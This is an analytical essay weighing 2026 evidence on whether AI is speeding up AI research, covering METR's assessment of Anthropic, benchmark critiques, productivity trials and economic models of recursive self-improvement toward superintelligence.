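The newer claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that many mathematicians consider the most important open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released only Lean code, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 machine-generated pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

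Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement is really the Riemann hypothesis and that no extra assumption has slipped in. IBTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that when Alpöge made his announcement, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved and an independent check of the files was running. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. By 26 November, Mowshowitz was describing the hypothesis as proved. He also reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, which should make it easier to examine.

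Both claims are therefore probably correct, though neither has been formally accepted. It is less clear how much they show about what AI can do alone. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a substitute for a step that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude then supplied crucial parts that he says he does not yet fully understand.

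The Navier–Stokes system needed less guidance, but it used as many as 10,000 agents at once and cost millions of dollars. OpenAI tried it on all six unsolved Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models.

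### Ord's objection and Patel's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that proof is only part of mathematics. He writes that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". The Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems are consistent with this, since people posed both long ago and wrote down what would count as an answer.

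Patel accepts the description but concludes that the ability to ask deep questions may matter less than people assume, because AI solved a Millennium problem without it. He also thinks it matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, and they care about many obscure conjectures mainly because a proof might lead to a new theory. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and will use one that works even if nobody can explain why.

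This is a good reply to Ord's point about theory, but it doesn't address how hard it is to check ideas. A computer can check a Lean proof cheaply and with near certainty. To check an idea for training models, researchers have to train one, which takes chips and time, and the result may be ambiguous. An idea that works on a small model can also fail on a large one. AI can therefore search through a million proof attempts much more easily than a million full training runs.

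METR ran an experiment close to the case Patel has in mind. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so the goal is clear and nobody needs a new theory. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. METR estimates that people would spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, so the better result was worth about $3,750 of human effort, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The apparent gains from two older models turned out to be random noise, a kind of false success that Lean would have prevented.

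The volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so the easy improvements had been made, and the models in the experiment are older than the one that tackled Navier–Stokes. The experiment therefore can't refute a forecast about 2027. But it suggests that doing well on open mathematical problems doesn't automatically carry over to AI research, even when the research problem is well defined. Repeating it with the latest models would be one of the more useful tests of Patel's argument.

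### Benchmarks and real work

Data on what AI does inside the companies that build it pose the most direct challenge to the benchmark trends. In November 2026, Naam argued that graphs like METR's are "badly misleading" about current abilities and future growth. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks at Google only when the work would take a person about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

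Horizons estimated from ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as Google's figure, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph imply.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Naam yet, but METR's explanation of its method addresses part of his argument. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows the code can be far quicker. Naam accepts that this could account for as much as a tenfold difference. Removing the full tenfold difference leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold, or around two doublings. At four months per doubling, a fixed gap of that size would delay a forecast by only about eight months.

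The speed of growth therefore matters more than the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve through the middle of those two ranges gives a rough time horizon for March and for October.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
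|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These are crude estimates, with only two data points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they suggest that both sides could be partly right. At 50% success, the horizon on real work has been growing nearly as fast as METR's, but at 80% it has hardly moved, as Naam says. The agents now finish many more long tasks but remain unreliable on fairly short ones.

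Some of that unreliability may come from how researchers use the agents. They probably delegate harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Google has published figures for only one period, so its data can't show whether this is also happening at Google.

Success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to fix.

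Whether the 50% or the 80% figure matters more depends on who catches the mistakes. If a person can quickly see that an attempt has failed, an agent that succeeds half the time on a two-hour task saves a lot of work. If nobody is checking, a project of 20 steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has about a 1% chance of finishing without a mistake. Recursive self-improvement with less and less human involvement is much closer to the second case, unless the agents learn to find their own errors. Slow growth at 80% is therefore a better reason to doubt the earliest dates than the 33-fold gap.

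## Evidence from inside the AI companies

Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies have released, which may be months behind the ones the companies use themselves. Anthropic made an exception in August 2026, when it let METR study its internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up its research and development. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also thought AI had probably caused most of the speed-up.

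### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on headcount, code and computing power. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

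METR's access was limited. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic denied a few of its requests for data. The interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR and did much of the data collection and analysis, so METR depended heavily on the company it was assessing.

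METR had reasons to expect a smaller speedup. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and past progress relied on adding compute, so a company would probably need a very large increase in some other input to speed up this much. Having seen the data, most of the METR staff on the project now think a doubling is likely, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

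The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR is less sure how far the speed-up extends to broader, vaguer work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds AI much weaker at such work than benchmarks suggest.

### The benchmark estimate

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own benchmark index, the AECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

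The table compares this estimate with others. A system card is the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI under other analysis choices | varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
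| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 times | not given |
| Ord's adjustment for a larger training run | 1.4 times | not given |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | not given |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the statistical uncertainty in METR's preferred analysis. When METR tried other statistical methods, changed its benchmarks and left out certain models, the range widened to between 1.1 and 2.9. However, Rodriguez writes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that almost every version still gave a result of around two, so 1.1 looks like an exception.

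Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October 2026. Nobody outside the company can test them, and the METR capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later covers only public models.

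The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case a comparison with them could understate its progress. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced.

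Toby Ord reached the same figure of 1.4 for a different reason. He points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models did, and that larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year and one large run adds an extra 5, that year's 15-point rise looks like a 1.5-fold acceleration, but scores rise by 10 again the next year.

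METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still reach the models in jumps. Evidence that scores kept rising quickly after Mythos would answer him better, and Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models provide it. Even if Ord is right, a lasting 1.4-fold speed-up would be substantial.

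### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's research pace has exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

Part of the argument is to rule out other causes of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code for hours by itself. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which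 makes the timing weaker evidence.

Staff told METR that AI mainly helps them do research and seldom does research on its own. One said they had found promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions might come soon. This is at most an early stage of recursive self-improvement.

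Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes how much of it METR credits to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, distinguishes the compute that trains a finished model from the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them on. He uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

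software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of both people and AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress only about 1.46 times as fast, because there is no more compute to test the extra ideas. Doubling both labour and compute makes progress twice as fast, with 55% of the speed-up attributed to labour. If both grew by the same factor in the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, labour would account for 55% of that 80%, or 44% of the whole. Tadepalli himself concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and he says that this does not depend on the exact equation.

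AI arguably still caused the growth in R&D compute indirectly, since Anthropic would otherwise have had less reason to buy it. Tadepalli's distinction is useful for forecasting, though, because better models can make researchers more productive without any new chips. If much of the speed-up came from experiment compute, sustaining it requires buying ever more chips.

### Whether the pace can keep rising

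Progress at a constant twice the old pace would not by itself make superintelligence imminent. October 2026 to the end of 2028 is two and a quarter years, so superintelligence would arrive in that time only if it was no more than about four and a half years away at the old pace. That limit falls to about three years if the true speed-up is 1.3 times, and rises to nearly seven if it is 3 times.

Nobody knows what the distance was, so much depends on whether research keeps getting faster. A bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or new ideas, could prevent this. METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and found no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck that would take effect in the next 12 months. Rodriguez reports that METR couldn't rule out progress getting a lot faster within six months.

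METR has little confidence in its finding on bottlenecks, since its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it. The finding covers only the period to about autumn 2027, so it doesn't rule out a bottleneck in 2028.

The doubling is some evidence against the strictest views about bottlenecks. If experiments had already been the limiting factor, more research labour could hardly have sped up progress so much. But Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that a shortage of compute could still slow progress a little later, which he always thought more plausible.

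METR also says its main estimate could be too high, either because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. METR says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further recently and because the index has sometimes understated the growth in what models can do in the real world. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun solving problems that had been open for decades.

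### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and say which conclusions depended on that material.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given other companies a roadmap for going faster. The concern is reasonable if the finding is right, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger METR is worried about. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, as McCandlish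 acknowledged.

The redactions make public criticism of the report less decisive. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. If so, METR's conclusion could hold even if the AECI estimate were badly wrong. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the hidden evidence is as strong as METR believes. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

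Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. Its future access depends partly on Anthropic's goodwill, but it has criticised the company. It compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Anthropic's own interests are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome rapid progress, but a high figure put it closer to a safety threshold it had set for itself.

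Future assessments may be easier to judge. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems under a separate arrangement, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. The employees can't access customer data or model architecture. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

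### The companies' own reports

Anthropic's earlier reports were harder to rely on than METR's assessment. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about AI use. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated R&D and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research, which is roughly what METR reported six months later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests of research ability.

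Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August, it said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR later analysed Anthropic's private numbers and calculated a factor of 1.97. If the factor was already 1.97 in August, Anthropic's statement was true, but readers could not have known how close the company was to the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic, in a later filing for its share sale, says it has now crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expects from its next models. About the implications, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating them.

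Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an independent rater might get a different number.

A 26% share of the work doesn't translate directly into faster progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest exactly as before, the whole would take 74% as long, which is about 1.35 times the old pace. To reach the 1.7 implied by METR's guess about AI's contribution, the remaining work would also have to go about a quarter faster. This fits what staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mostly by helping people do it. But the calculation treats every piece of work as equally important, and Claude may be leading the easier pieces.

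OpenAI has published the more detailed data on individual tasks described in the previous section. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. If that was still true in October, when the agents succeeded at 35% of those tasks, they were completing fewer than one in five without help.

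These figures measure how much agents can do, while METR's figure measures how fast a company's models improve. An agent that succeeds at most tasks may still do little to speed up that improvement if those tasks weren't holding up progress.

### Staff polls and controlled trials

The most dramatic numbers come from informal polls of Anthropic employees on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Those using the most capable internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

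METR has seen how wrong such answers can be. In 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

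That trial is weak evidence about whether AI slows down Anthropic's researchers in late 2026, because the developers used models from early 2025, knew their code extremely well and had high standards for what they would accept. Its finding that people can badly misjudge how much faster AI makes them, even straight after doing the work, probably does carry over. The developers took 1.19 times as long with AI but thought they had taken 0.8 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 12 by 1.5 would still leave a productivity gain of about eightfold, so an error of that size wouldn't explain away the polls, although people may misjudge large gains by much more than small ones.

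METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI made developers faster. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result ruled out no effect. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the trial may well have understated how much AI helps. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, which makes it difficult to run an unbiased trial of the newest models.

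The polls and METR's doubling conflict less than they appear to. In Tadepalli's equation, 12 times as much research labour with no extra compute makes software progress 3.9 times as fast. Models also improve through more training compute. If software and compute had each contributed half of the earlier progress and only software sped up, overall progress would be about 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range. METR says that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace. They are also consistent with several other figures, because a severalfold error in the polls changes the result by a much smaller factor.

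The remark about trying ten ideas suggests another reason for the gap. A researcher who tests ten ideas in the time one used to take may fairly call herself ten times as productive, but if she would previously have rejected nine of them as unpromising, research as a whole has advanced by much less than that.

### When the original researchers judge the agents

Another way to test research done by AI is to have experts judge it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because the work was unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol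 gave a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to an unfamiliar one. Both models are also older than the internal ones behind the latest part of Anthropic's acceleration. Still, the agents had to decide what would count as a convincing answer as well as write the code, and the AECI largely leaves out that kind of judgement. Their failure is compatible with METR's doubling, because a researcher who can hand over all the engineering may work much faster even if she has to supply the judgement herself. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI could already run a research department without people. Repeating the study with Anthropic's unreleased models would show whether newer agents do better.

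## Models of AI research speeding itself up

METR found that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast over the past year as it had before. To predict whether the pace will keep rising, forecasters need to model recursive self-improvement, the loop in which each AI model helps build the next one sooner.

Such a loop might not cause the intelligence explosion Good was sure of, because each improvement can also make the next one harder to find.

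### The equation and its deciding quantity

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe innovation in general. A simple version for AI software is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency. When it doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. dA/dt is how fast A is rising. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. λ (lambda) is how strongly extra effort speeds up discovery, and β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

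Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, R^λ × A^(−β). This stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. At a constant growth rate, software efficiency therefore doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. Whether AI research speeds itself up in this model depends on this ratio, usually written r.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort because the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last if r is above one, but takes longer if r is below one, even though no human is slowing the research down. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough to cause an explosion.

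### What happens from a pace of twice normal

An "old-pace year" is the amount of progress that used to take a year. At twice the old pace, the first old-pace year takes six months. If each old-pace year then doubles the pace, the next ones take three months, one and a half months, and so on. The total stays under 12 months, however many old-pace years are added. If the pace instead stays at twice the old pace, ten old-pace years take five years.

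The table adds two cases, one in between and one below. The values of r are based on the assumptions that progress comes only from software, efficiency used to triple each year, and λ is one.

| Change in pace with each old-pace year | r | First three old-pace years take | Ten old-pace years take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2.7 | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | just under 12 months |
| Rises by 20% | 1.2 | 6, 5 and 4.2 months | 2.5 years |
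| Stays the same | 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| Falls by 10% | 0.9 | 6, 6.7 and 7.4 months | 8.4 years |

If r is slightly above one, the acceleration sustains itself, but it would not produce superintelligence next year unless superintelligence was already close. If the pace rose by 20% each time, the next 12 months would bring a little over two years of progress at the old pace. The dramatic forecasts hold only if r is well above one or AI's contribution to research grows faster than software efficiency.

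The 20% case also has a finite limit, because it would fit infinitely many years of progress at the old pace into three years. That is impossible, so something has to stop the speedup, and the disagreement is about whether it stops before or after superintelligence.

### What could slow the loop

Computing power is the most discussed limit. Researchers have to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, a tenfold increase in AI researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips. One attempt to measure how far labour can substitute for experiment compute was inconclusive.

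AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Patel adds that agent use by the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This suggests the agents are valuable, since OpenAI has other uses for those chips, but growth like that can't continue for long.

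Better software may also depend on bigger training runs. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is the model's capability and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further software improvements do nothing until the company gets more chips. They also point out that researchers may have found improvements that suit large runs because companies were busy building large runs. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have found other kinds.

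Progress also takes time because a company can't use most software improvements until it has trained a model with them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this delay to the AI Futures Model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell made the related argument that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI had automated all research. Even if a thousand agents can test ideas at the same time, they can't run an experiment until they have the results needed to design it.

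Tasks that AI can't do may matter most in the near term. Suppose software has two necessary parts with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and the compute each part needs adds up, so that overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If the two start out equal and AI improves only the second, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some parts also have a natural ceiling. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, it can improve at most twofold.

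AI will probably help most where results take few resources to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and least where they take many, such as designing a new architecture. Progress could then become very fast in software and mathematics while staying slow in messier fields. AI might pass the SAR milestone this way while remaining well short of superintelligence. But a system very good at improving software might also discover how to learn new fields from few examples, and the gap could then close quickly.

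Data and money could be limits too. Much of what looks like better software may be better training data, which AI might or might not learn to produce. Better models bring in revenue that buys more chips, which adds a second, slower feedback loop. Local opposition to data centres can interrupt that loop, and at least 20 American projects were cancelled after such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

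METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would take effect within a year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis. Any of the limits above could take longer than that to appear. A speedup that produced ten years' worth of progress at the old pace before stalling would be more than enough to justify alarm.

### How strong the loop was in September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop. Their condition for acceleration that sustains itself without more people or chips is

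r × u × c > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third term, c, is the number of points the index rises each time software efficiency grows about 2.7-fold. It appears to be about 6.5, based on past models. The calculation assumes that r is one, because software efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. With these values, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

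The evidence on u is poor. Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but was getting stronger and might soon do so.

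Their conclusion depends heavily on r. The paper lists several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold, as the paper assumes | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

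With the tenfold estimate, the 9% they calculated would already be above the threshold. The tenfold and 3.5-fold estimates are arguably more relevant than the two lower ones, because they cover all of a model's training and not just its first and largest stage. But if research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's use of agents suggests, r would be lower and the threshold higher.

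The fourfold productivity gain is also doubtful, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Lifland and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated the gain in AI research labour at only 1.7-fold. Over 16 points, that is about 3% per point, so the loop would have to be nearly five times as strong to sustain itself. Naam's estimate in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* is close to this, with a shortfall of roughly five to ten times. Naam added that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

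Both analyses came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic. In October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated their productivity gain at 12-fold, three times the spring figure. Half a year's progress at the recent rate is about eight ECI points. If the October model was that far ahead of the spring's best, the gain grew by about 15% per point, which matches Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. This result is fragile because the polls are weak evidence, nobody outside Anthropic knows the gap in points, and total research effort rises by less than people's productivity does. Still, it suggests that the loop was strengthening during 2026.

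### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress means AI is speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

She argues that progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so if AI speeds up only the software, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She estimates that it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if training compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

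Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiment compute, as in the equation Tadepalli used. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute doesn't grow any faster, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Her range of two to three for software progress therefore becomes four to nine for labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra thinks that after several months at this pace the gain may now be around tenfold, though much more or less is plausible. She compares it to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside. Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report, which lends some support to both figures, although she knew the staff figure when she made her estimate.

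Cotra then lets the acceleration compound. As models improve, they speed up researchers more, which improves the models further. She wrote that this case, in which the pace keeps doubling, "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The word "naively" matters, because her point about easy ideas running out is also a reason to doubt that the pace will keep doubling. In the equation above, a one-off tenfold increase in research effort makes progress jump, but the pace then drifts back towards its old level as ideas get harder to find. To keep progress at twice its old pace, AI has to keep getting more useful to researchers, and to double the pace again, it has to get more useful much faster. The polls suggest that it has been doing so, but they are the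 weakest part of the evidence.

### Davidson's two models

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, built one of the first detailed models of AI speeding up AI research in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that the model extended Cotra's earlier forecast of when companies could afford enough compute to train human-level AI. Davidson added the help that AI would give to AI research along the way. In his model, about three years pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

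According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding the feedback loop moved the median date for AGI only from 2053 to 2043. Even 2043 now looks late to many forecasters, so such models don't always predict AGI too early.

His new toy model, which the AI Futures Project used in November, is much simpler. It gives superintelligence in around a year, but only in a software-only singularity, which assumes that r is comfortably above one and that chips don't become a bottleneck. The model shows how quickly AI could advance in that case, but not how likely the case is.

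### The AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November

Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's assessment within five days. Starting from the 1.7-fold AI speed-up implied by METR's figures, they used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
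| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gains | mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas to test. Lifland and colleagues extend its recent growth in a straight line, without letting AI speed it up further, and project a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Both dates rest on the assumptions that taste will keep improving steadily and that they have correctly judged how much of it a SAR needs.

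The estimate based on ECI points depends on how much automation there was a year ago. It is December 2027 if staff reports of their productivity are accurate, but July if AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened within twelve months, making the trend steeper.

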